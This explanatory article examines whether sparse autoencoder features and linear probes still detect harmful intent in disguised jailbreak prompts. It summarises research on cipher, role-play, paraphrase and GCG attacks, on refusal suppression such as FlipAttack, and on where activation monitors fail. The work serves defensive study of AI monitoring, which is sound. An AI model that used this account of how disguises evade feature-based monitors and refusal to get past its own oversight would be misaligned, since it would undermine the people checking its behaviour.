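# Do sparse autoencoder features stay interpretable on deceptive or adversarial prompts?

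## Sparse autoencoder features and disguised prompts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active units. Researchers call these units features, and most come with a brief description in plain language, such as "scam emails". Features could be useful for safety work. If one represents requests to do harm, anyone with access to the model's internals could monitor it to catch such requests, however the model answers.

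A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks disguise the request by rewording it, wrapping it in a story or putting it into code. The descriptions of features come from ordinary text, so it is an open question whether the same features still pick out harmful intent in disguised requests. Harmful intent here means that the user asks for help in doing harm, whether or not the model complies. This section covers deception in the prompt, not whether features reveal a model's own lying.

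### From activation to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector for every token, a long list of numbers called the activation. The individual numbers rarely mean much by themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions from the activations, without being given a list of concepts.

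It has two parts. The encoder computes a value for each feature i from the activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a row of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned bias, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. The feature is active when its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the average, over very many activations, of

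‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise cut the penalty to almost nothing by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to match. The formula has no term for meaning or harm. Researchers hope that making the code sparse will also make it interpretable.

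L0 is the number of features active on a token. Three variants of the encoder keep L0 low in different ways.

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest to the penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero, so that the designer fixes L0 in advance.
- JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and gives zero otherwise.

Much of the work on disguised prompts relies on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

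A toy example shows what information the code can lose. It has a two-dimensional activation, x = (2, 1), and a ReLU encoder with three features.

| Feature | Encoder row | Bias | Before ReLU | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.7) | −2.5 | 2.1 − 2.5 = −0.4 | 0 |

Only feature 1 is active. If its decoder direction is (1, 0) and the decoder has no bias, the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which misses (0.5, 1) of the activation. The squared length of this error is 1.25, a quarter of the activation's squared length of 5. In the first dimension, the feature is present but too weak by 0.5. The second dimension is missing from the reconstruction entirely. If the model used the second dimension to represent harm in the request, the activation would contain that information but the list of active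 features would not, and even well-written feature labels could not recover it.

If a slightly different wording moved the activation in the toy case to (2, 1.3), feature 2 would come out at 0.1 and join the list. A small shift can determine whether a feature appears at all, which matters a good deal when someone chooses the wording deliberately.

### Where the labels come from

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the models under study on a sample of 10 million tokens, mostly the kind of text used to train language models, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths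 listed, and asked it for a concise description. They put the cost at about $200 per million features.

A label also needs a score, which can be computed in several ways. In simulation, a model given only the label predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Detection is coarser, because the model uses the label to judge whole excerpts as activating the feature or not. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones on which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings and found the closest agreement for fuzzing, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They also propose an intervention score for labels that describe a feature's effect on the output of the model being studied. It measures how much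 better the label fits text that this model writes with the feature turned up than text it writes normally.

Whether a feature gets a label, and which label it gets, depends partly on the texts sampled. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were specific and concise but missed many of the weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes gave labels too broad to mean much. In one SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated in the 10 million tokens sampled, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that choices made in writing an explanation also influence its score, and proposes judging features directly from the texts that activate them.

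A high score for the label "harmful requests" therefore means that the label sorts excerpts from a general corpus well. It is weak evidence of how well the label works on requests written in cipher or placed inside a film script, because the sample contained few such texts, if any. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a newer method, in which an AI agent treats a label as a hypothesis, runs code to test it, then refines and ranks the candidates. Such an agent could in principle test a label on disguised prompts, while the one-pass pipeline has no step for doing so.

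### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the hope that SAE features might expose harmful requests comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs had features for developing biological weapons, scam emails, secrecy and backdoors in code. A more general harm feature was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, that feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the model's refusal.

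Two further results suggested that the features detect more than particular words. The first came from steering, which means raising or lowering chosen features while the model runs. Raising the scam-email feature could make Claude write a scam email that its training would ordinarily have led it to decline. The second was that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. A feature for harm might likewise stay active when a harmful prompt is disguised.

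Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They were not surprised that such features exist in a model that has read about every kind of wrongdoing, and thought the interesting question was when the features are active. They had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds to texts that fit its description, and the multilingual test of the bridge feature was only a basic check on this. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The SAE's training data also contained no text in the chat format, which jailbreaks use. Finally, the methamphetamine question shows a harm feature responding to a request that nobody had tried to disguise.

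### Five ways to hide a request

Disguised prompts differ in what they keep from the original request. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreaks into wrappers, which embed the original request in a template, and rewrites, which rephrase it. A finer division into five kinds is more useful for examining which features stay active.

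A paraphrased prompt makes the same request in different words, so a feature that responds to certain harmful words may not activate on it. Five of the twelve fixed attacks that Assogba and colleagues use are paraphrases that recast the request as an act of persuasion, for example by appealing to evidence or to an expert's authority.

A role-play wrapper, by contrast, keeps the request word for word and adds a script that casts the model as a character who has no rules. Since the harmful words remain, a feature tied to them could stay active even when the prompt gets past the model's refusal. The unchanged wording also lets researchers compare the same tokens with and without the script, as Assogba and colleagues do to see which features change.

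Encoding and translation replace the request's familiar wording with a cipher, a scheme such as base64 that turns text into strings of letters and digits, or a language rare in the training data. The model must recover the meaning before any feature can reflect it, and it may fail to do so. None of the twelve attacks just mentioned uses a cipher or translation, so results on them cannot be assumed to hold for encoded or translated prompts without further testing.

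A prompt can also hide a harmful request without an invented character, by placing it inside a task that looks like ordinary work, such as drafting an encyclopaedia article or completing a data file. Assogba and colleagues count such formats among the wrappers. The harmful part may make up a small share of the tokens. The features for the innocent task are correctly active, but they may leave little room for features of the harmful part in a list of the most active ones.

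Machine-optimised text comes from a search algorithm. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to find promising token swaps, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The output often looks like gibberish, and few such strings will occur in any corpus used to write feature labels. Unlike other kinds of disguised prompt, machine-optimised text can be produced by a search that targets the features themselves. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) adapts GCG to change which features are active by altering a single token. It distinguishes co-operative settings, where the provider and user of an explanation share the same goals, from adversarial ones, where their goals conflict. Researchers write and score labels in the co-operative setting.

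Real attacks mix these kinds freely. Harmless prompts can also look harmful. In research notes from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such prompts by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful-looking text, or by telling it to ignore the harmful item in a list. They call these hard negatives, and they call harmful prompts that look harmless hard positives. A test needs both hard negatives and hard positives. A feature that was active on every mention of a weapon would catch many jailbreaks, but it would also flag a request to count the words in a text about weapons.

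### Four claims in one phrase

To say that a feature "stays interpretable" on disguised prompts is to make at least four claims, and each of them can fail while the others hold:

1. The feature is active when the concept is present (sensitivity).
2. It is silent when the concept is absent (specificity).
3. Its label still predicts its activity.
4. It still plays the same part in the model's behaviour.

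Bricken and colleagues tested a few features on ordinary text for sensitivity, specificity and effect on the model's output. Their feature for Arabic script was quite specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature was less sensitive, missing several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the". Another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places, so a classifier that used both would not be affected, but a person watching only the feature labelled "Arabic script" would miss the prefix there. Bricken and colleagues also argued that a good description should make sense on a diverse set of texts, including artificial or unusual ones written to test it, and disguised prompts are a demanding case of this.

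Low sensitivity is easy to overlook because a list of texts that activate a feature omits those that should have activated it but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, had it write 10 similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they kept had an interpretability score of 0.9 or more. Of these, 82 were activated by at most half of the new texts, and 23 by at most a fifth. Human raters who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so poor imitations do not explain the failures.

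Most well-labelled features pass the test, and 82 of 1,347, about 6%, fail. But the filters had already removed rare features and those that were not reliably active on their own shortened excerpts, which Tian and colleagues note may favour simple features. The test also called for new texts that resemble the originals in meaning without repeating long passages from them, whereas a disguised prompt is written so that a harmful request does not resemble the usual examples.

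The claim about behaviour needs separate evidence, because a label that predicts a feature's activity well may not describe the feature's effect on the output well. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between the two. In a successful jailbreak, the general harm feature might be active and accurately labelled but no longer lead to a refusal. An observer would still detect the request, but it would be wrong to describe the feature as "the one that makes the model refuse".

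### Probes, and how to score them

Checking any of this over thousands of prompts requires a classifier, and the standard one is the linear probe. Researchers label prompts as harmful or harmless, collect the model's activations on them, and fit a weighted sum of the activation's dimensions that separates the two groups. Such a probe is called dense because it uses every dimension. It is fitted directly to the activations instead of the SAE features, so in the toy case above it could use the second dimension, which the features had lost.

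A k-sparse probe uses only k of the SAE's features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) choose the k features whose average values differ most between the two groups in the training data, then fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to them. When k is 16, a person can read the labels of all the features the probe uses. The argument for such probes is that a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data, and so work better on prompts unlike that data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. Smith and colleagues found that probes on a few features did worse than dense probes for harmful intent.

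The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes but less useful for judging a monitor, which needs a threshold.

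To detect harmful intent from the features of a disguised prompt, the model must decode the request, the SAE must represent the decoded meaning, the label must describe what the SAE represents, and a reader or classifier must recognize the intent. A missed prompt alone doesn't show which step failed, but comparisons can narrow down the cause. If a dense probe finds nothing, the model may not have decoded the cipher. If the dense probe succeeds but a probe on the features fails, the SAE or the choice of features is suspect. If the probe on the features succeeds but a person reading their labels notices nothing wrong, the labels are suspect.

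## Whether the model itself recognises the hidden request

Features can only reflect information that the language model has already extracted from the text. Suppose a user sends a harmful request in a cipher that the model cannot decode. The activation then holds information about odd strings of letters, and perhaps about ciphers in general, but a feature for harmful requests should stay inactive. Because the user still means harm, a test that only counted inactive features would record a miss and attribute it to the SAE rather than the model.

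This problem is most serious for encoded prompts. The attacker needs an encoding that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. If the model cannot read the encoding, it cannot answer the request, and the attack fails.

### Which disguises a model can read

Small open models cannot always read encoded requests. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested three models on base64 and ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. None of them could decode ROT13. Llama 3.1 8B could not decode base64 either, while Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B sometimes answered base64 requests. Orgad and colleagues sent the two Qwen models 150 harmful requests in base64 and graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 for a refusal or a harmless reply and 1 for a fully compliant and specific one.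 About 21% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger one's scored above 0.3. On the remaining prompts, an inactive harm feature may be correct if the model failed to read the request, or a miss if the model read it and refused.

Success rates alone cannot separate those two cases. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to resist jailbreaks and also attacked the original, undefended models for comparison. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer for each of five original models.

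| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Base64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ROT13 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vowels removed | 0.5 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Words reversed (FlipAttack) | 10.0 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 82.0 | 61.0 |

Base64, ROT13 and vowel removal succeeded 1.3% of the time on average, and most of that came from vowel removal. Base64 and ROT13 succeeded less often than sending the request undisguised. Qwen 2.5 14B appears in both studies, and Orgad and colleagues found that it cannot decode ROT13, which is enough to explain its zero success rate without any refusal. The zeros for ROT13 are therefore not good evidence of safety training.

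FlipAttack reverses the order of the words in a request and tells the model how to restore it. Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 82% of these prompts, which it could hardly have done without recovering the requests. FlipAttack also tells the model to disregard ethics and forbids words such as "sorry", so the 82% doesn't depend only on how well the model reads reversed text. Still, the result shows that the model can understand a scrambled request, although it almost never answers the same kind of request in base64.

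All of these models are open and have at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models may well decode base64 and ROT13 easily, so anyone testing features on encoded prompts has to check whether the specific model they are using can decode them.

Translation seems to be less of an obstacle to comprehension. Orgad and colleagues used Google Translate to translate harmful requests into nine languages. Llama 3.1 8B's average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.026 in English to 0.107 in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 0.153 in Korean. These scores are low, but the classifier gives higher scores to answers that are specific to the request, so Llama must have understood at least some of the translations. The Qwen models' average scores fell slightly under translation, and again we can't tell from the score whether they understood less or refused more.

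Machine-optimised text can lead a model off topic even when the request is in plain English. Orgad and colleagues used GCG to search for a suffix that would work on many requests at once. On the two Qwen models, the suffix produced compliant answers about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. The answers don't show whether the activations still represented the harmful request as the model wrote them, and finding out would require a probe.

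### Five ciphers and one probe

The clearest evidence on what happens inside a model comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026). They built linear probes that score a conversation token by token to detect harmful requests, mainly about biological and chemical weapons. Their own design averages the probe's scores over 16-token windows and classifies the conversation using the eight highest averages, so that a single alarming word has less influence. They trained it on activations from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on plain text.

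He and colleagues then encoded the users' messages with five ciphers that are rare in training data. They ran the same probe, unchanged, on the ordinary model and on versions fine-tuned to read each cipher. The fine-tuning used encoded chats from a public collection and examples that explained the cipher's rule.

| Cipher | What it does to the text | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, fine-tuned model |
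| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCII | Replaces each character with its numeric code | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Fibonacci | Reorders the letters of each word by a fixed rule | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Polybius | Replaces each letter with its row and column in a grid | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Adjacent swap | Swaps neighbouring letters within each word | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| WALNUT50 | Replaces each letter with another, always the same one | 0.615 | 0.987 |

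(The paper's abstract puts the result at "over 98.85%", but with this probe only the adjacent swap passes that mark.)

The probe does poorly on enciphered prompts with the ordinary model, but the same probe, with the same weights, comes close to its plain-text score once the model has been fine-tuned to read the cipher. The ordinary model's inability to understand the prompt therefore explains the low score, which would otherwise have looked like a failure of the probe. Because the probe never trained on these ciphers, the fine-tuned model must represent a decoded request much as it represents a plain one, at least in the directions the probe uses.

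Without fine-tuning, the four probes that He and colleagues tested scored between 0.57 and 0.67, a little better than guessing. The probes could reach these scores without the model even partly understanding the prompts, because most of the ciphers preserve traces of the original, such as its length and punctuation, and harmful and harmless prompts may differ in these. The adjacent swap, which preserves the most, also gave the highest scores for three of the four probes. A weak score on an unreadable cipher is therefore better treated as the baseline than as a sign of comprehension.

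It is less clear how far the result extends to a model without fine-tuning. A thousand training steps on one cipher should teach a model to read it fluently. A model that decodes base64 haltingly and gets some words wrong may form the same representation of the request only after several steps of decoding, or never.

The probe reads the outputs of the attention components at every layer, whereas an SAE usually reads a single layer, often at the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output. So the experiment shows that the information is present somewhere in the model, but not necessarily that a given SAE receives it. He et al. found that probes on the residual stream did worse than probes on the attention outputs or on the outputs of the MLP, the other main component. For Llama 3.1, the difference was small in the biology tests and large in the chemistry tests.

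Languages that the model already reads need no fine-tuning. When He and colleagues trained the probe only on English conversations, it scored 0.999 on English and 0.997 on all other languages combined. Because the second score is combined, the probe could do much worse on a rare language without noticeably lowering it.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model may represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its own refusal. Researchers have often conflated the two, partly because they measured both at the last token before the answer. Chat models wrap the user's message in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the last word of the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last token of the template. Both activations can contain information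 from the whole request.

When Zhao and colleagues left out the closing template tokens, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused fell from 96% to 58.9%. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B.

To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues computed two average activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other prompts by

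s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

where h is the prompt's activation, the two μ are the averages, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point the same way. A prompt with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 would have s = 0.2, which places it with the refused harmful requests.

The informative prompts are harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. An accepted harmful request should have a positive s if the activation reflects harm and a negative s if it reflects refusal. In all three models, the average scores followed harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the template, though in Llama 2 the refusal pattern appeared only in the later layers. These are averages, so scores for individual prompts can still have the opposite sign.

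Clusters only show a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also tried steering. They took a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal would begin. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", which a direction that merely made the model refuse could not have done. Adding the refusal direction from the template position still tended to produce "No".

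Zhao and colleagues examined jailbreaks that use GCG suffixes, persuasive rewording and scripted templates. Some lowered the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. In these cases, the prospects for detecting disguised requests are better, because the activations still contain the harmfulness information even when the model complies.

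Orgad and colleagues found a similar separation in newer models by deleting weights. They scored each weight by how much it contributed to harmful answers, then zeroed the weights that mattered for those answers but little for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, yet the models could still largely tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the danger. The recognition tests used undisguised requests, so they don't show that the models can recognise disguised ones.

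The pruned models often refused even when asked only whether a request was harmful, and Orgad and colleagues had to write the first words of the answer for them to bring out their ability to judge this. If researchers test comprehension by asking a model to decode or judge a prompt, a refusal would therefore not show that the model failed to understand it.

### When a jailbreak succeeds

Refusal explains much of whether a jailbreak works. Coalson and Hong computed a refusal direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction from four undefended models raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to between 60% and 92%. All six jailbreaks they studied weakened the model's activation along it, by up to 83%.

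Coalson and Hong also ran a more direct test on a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. FlipAttack succeeded on 82% of prompts and weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction while the model was answering, the success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. So in this model, the attack worked by suppressing refusal.

A missing refusal does not mean that a jailbreak succeeded. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in their pruned models, many of the answers to harmful requests were incoherent or repeated endlessly. The Qwen models that wrote about fitness had not refused either. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model has read the request, does not refuse it, and can write a useful answer.

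If researchers looking for features label only successful jailbreaks as positive, the features that best separate them from failed ones may represent compliance, or the absence of refusal. Those features could fail to activate on an unsuccessful jailbreak that made the same request. Labelling prompts by what the user asked for avoids this problem.

### Where in the conversation to look

Whether a feature seems to work can depend on the token position at which it is read. For example, a feature might be active at the last template token whenever a plain request is harmful. Harm and refusal nearly always occur together on plain prompts, so a labelling model could reasonably call the feature "harmful requests". If it really represents refusal, a jailbreak will deactivate it, and an observer will conclude that the model no longer recognises the harm, although evidence of recognition may be present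 a few tokens earlier, at the end of the user's message. The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that this earlier position is the better place to look for intent. Reading features at both positions would show whether a jailbreak had affected recognition or only refusal.

For some disguises, the end of the prompt is still too early to look for features that represent the hidden request. For example, a prompt can ask the model to join the first letters of several words and then explain how to make the thing they spell. The model may assemble the word only as it writes its answer, in which case a feature for the concept might not be active anywhere in the prompt. Once the word is written out, the model can read it like any other text. The same could happen with ciphers when a model writes out the decoded message before acting on it.

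A monitor that reads features only on the prompt would miss such cases, so it has to keep reading them during the answer. The probes of He and colleagues work this way, updating their estimate at every token of an exchange between user and assistant. But by the time a feature becomes active, the model has begun to respond, so a monitor can prevent harm only if it can stop the answer partway. Whether it does so in time depends on how much of the useful content the model produces before the feature becomes active.

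## What the autoencoder keeps and loses on unusual inputs

Even if a model's activation represents the harm in a disguised request, someone reading the features sees only the part of the activation that the SAE encodes. An SAE is trained on a large sample of activations, and nothing in its training makes it work well on activations unlike those. On an unfamiliar prompt, it may leave the harm out of the features, spread it over many weak ones, or represent it with features that usually mean something else.

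### Two signs of an unfamiliar activation

Nobody has a list of the concepts present in an activation, so researchers look for indirect signs that the activation lies outside what the SAE learned. One sign is a larger reconstruction error, because the reconstruction misses any part of the activation that points in a direction no combination of active features covers. Papers often report the reverse measure, explained variance, which is the share of variation among activations that the reconstructions reproduce.

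The other sign is a higher L0. If an SAE has one feature pointing north and another pointing east, an activation that points north turns on only the first, but one that points north-east turns on both, and together they may reconstruct it perfectly. In thousands of dimensions, a new direction can overlap slightly with many features, and each overlap that is large enough turns on another feature, which raises L0.

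The two signs need not appear together. An activation at right angles to every feature's direction turns on few features but leaves a large error. A TopK SAE has a fixed L0 (number of active features), so an unfamiliar input can show up only in the error.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They used the Pile, a collection of web text, for one SAE and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, for the other. They put both kinds of text into the model's chat format. Each SAE showed both signs on the kind of text it had not been trained on.

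| SAE's training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |

Each SAE used 12 to 14 more features on the unfamiliar text but explained 5 to 7 percentage points less of the variance. Neither test set consisted of attacks, so a fairly ordinary change of text is enough to cause both changes.

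### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signs in one number, which they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x is the activation, z is the list of feature values, and D holds the decoder directions, so Dz is the reconstruction. The left term is the squared error divided by s, the median error on the SAE's training data, so a value of 2 means the error is twice that of a typical training activation.

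The right-hand term measures how surprising the active features are. In it, pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i was active. With natural logarithms, the weight log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) is 2.2 for a feature active on one example in ten, 4.6 for one in a hundred and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The weight is negative for a feature active on more than half the examples. Each weight is multiplied by the feature's value, so strong activity in rare features raises the score most.

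As an example, take s = 2 and an SAE with three features.

| Part of the score | Ordinary activation | Unusual activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error term | 2 / 2 = 1.0 | 5 / 2 = 2.5 |
| Feature A, active on 10% of training examples | 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 | 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 |
| Feature B, active on 1% | 0 | 1 × 4.6 = 4.6 |
| Feature C, active on 0.1% | 0 | 1 × 6.9 = 6.9 |
| Energy score | 7.6 | 18.4 |

The error more than doubles, but most of the rise in the score comes from the two rare features. Rare features probably account for most of the rise in real scores too. In a small model that Suresh and colleagues trained on children's stories, the mean score was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half the words had typos. If s is on the same scale as the numerator, the error term should be near 1 on clean text, so almost all of the score would come from the features.

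A high energy score can therefore come from either a rare topic that the SAE represents correctly or a strange input that it represents badly. For example, a feature for nerve agents might be active on one training example in 100,000, which would give it a weight of 11.5. If someone asks openly about nerve agents and the feature takes a value of 4, it adds 46 to the score, even though the SAE has represented the topic correctly.

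The score detects typos well, separating clean stories from misspelled ones with an AUROC of 0.815 when 20% of the words had typos and 0.999 when 80% did. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far an activation lies from the bulk of the training data, doesn't require an SAE and reached 0.762 and 0.982, respectively.

### Misspelled stories and successful jailbreaks

To be sure that typos would be unfamiliar to their model, Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. They trained SAEs on the model's activations and tested them on 50 other stories, misspelling more and more of the words. They did this by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on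 the keyboard, or changing the capitals.

When every word had a typo, the stories activated nearly 30% more features in the sixth of the model's eight layers. This figure counts the distinct features active anywhere in a story, which is not the same as L0. Misspelled text contains more varied letter sequences, so the count could rise even if no single token activated more features.

The number of active features rose less in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data must have included many typos. Suresh and colleagues misspelled 75% of the words in the questions of MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice test built to avoid questions that models were trained on. The number of active features rose by about 10%, and accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%.

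Suresh and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Another language model graded the answers, and 4,571 of the prompts (46%) counted as successful. The researchers then measured feature activity at the last token of each prompt, using an SAE with 65,536 features that Goodfire had trained on chats. Of the 100 features whose activity correlated most with success, an average of 10.2 were active on a successful jailbreak, compared with 5.3 on a failed one. L0 across all features was also higher for successful jailbreaks. They interpret this to mean that successful jailbreaks put the model in an unfamiliar state, where "spurious" concepts interfere with refusal.

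If so, removing the extra features should restore the refusals. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the layers below the SAE so that the feature values on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average values on failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model did not refuse more of the harmless prompts that look harmful (3.5% before, 3.0% after), and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 0.09%.

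### Are the extra features spurious?

A feature is spurious on a prompt if it is active when its concept is absent. Showing that the extra features are spurious would require comparing their labels with the prompts, which Suresh and colleagues did not do. They write that their framework "does not rely on specific local features to be consistent or interpretable".

The extra features might well be accurate. One successful jailbreak casts the model as a private investigator in a noir story and asks it to find a famous author's home address. Features for detectives, fiction, celebrities and broken rules would all accurately describe this prompt. It contains more than a blunt request for the address, and the activations at the last token may reflect this. The word "spurious" fits the misspelled stories better, since an SAE trained on text without typos is unlikely to have a feature for typos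 and must represent them with features for something else.

The difference between 10.2 and 5.3 also comes partly from how the features were selected. The 100 features were chosen from 65,536 because they correlated most with success, so they appear more often in the successful prompts partly by chance. Choosing the features on one half of the prompts and counting them on the other half would show how much of the gap remains. The rise in overall L0 doesn't have this problem, but feature counts give only a weak signal. A classifier that relied on the count of extra features distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for labeling every prompt a failure.

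The comparison is also weak evidence about harmful intent, because features that separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones may represent compliance or how the request was disguised. Suresh and colleagues say they did not aim to compare adversarial prompts with harmless ones.

The fine-tuning result has a similar limitation. Fine-tuning trained the model to treat successful jailbreaks like prompts it refuses, and the target average values presumably include those of the features that lead to refusal. Matching these averages could bring refusals back whether or not the removed features were spurious. A useful control would be to fine-tune the model the same way on raw activations, without an SAE. If that worked equally well, we could learn little about features from the original result.

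An unusually high L0 or energy score suggests that a prompt differs from the SAE's training data and that the SAE's feature labels are less reliable for that prompt, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activation at one intermediate layer with its SAE reconstruction, so the later layers received only what the features had kept. They did this in six open models with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, then attacked the models with GCG and with BEAST, which searches for a harmful suffix without using gradients. GCG had a median success rate of 55.0% on the original models and 19.05% on those with the SAE. For BEAST, the rates were 19.35% and 9.7%.

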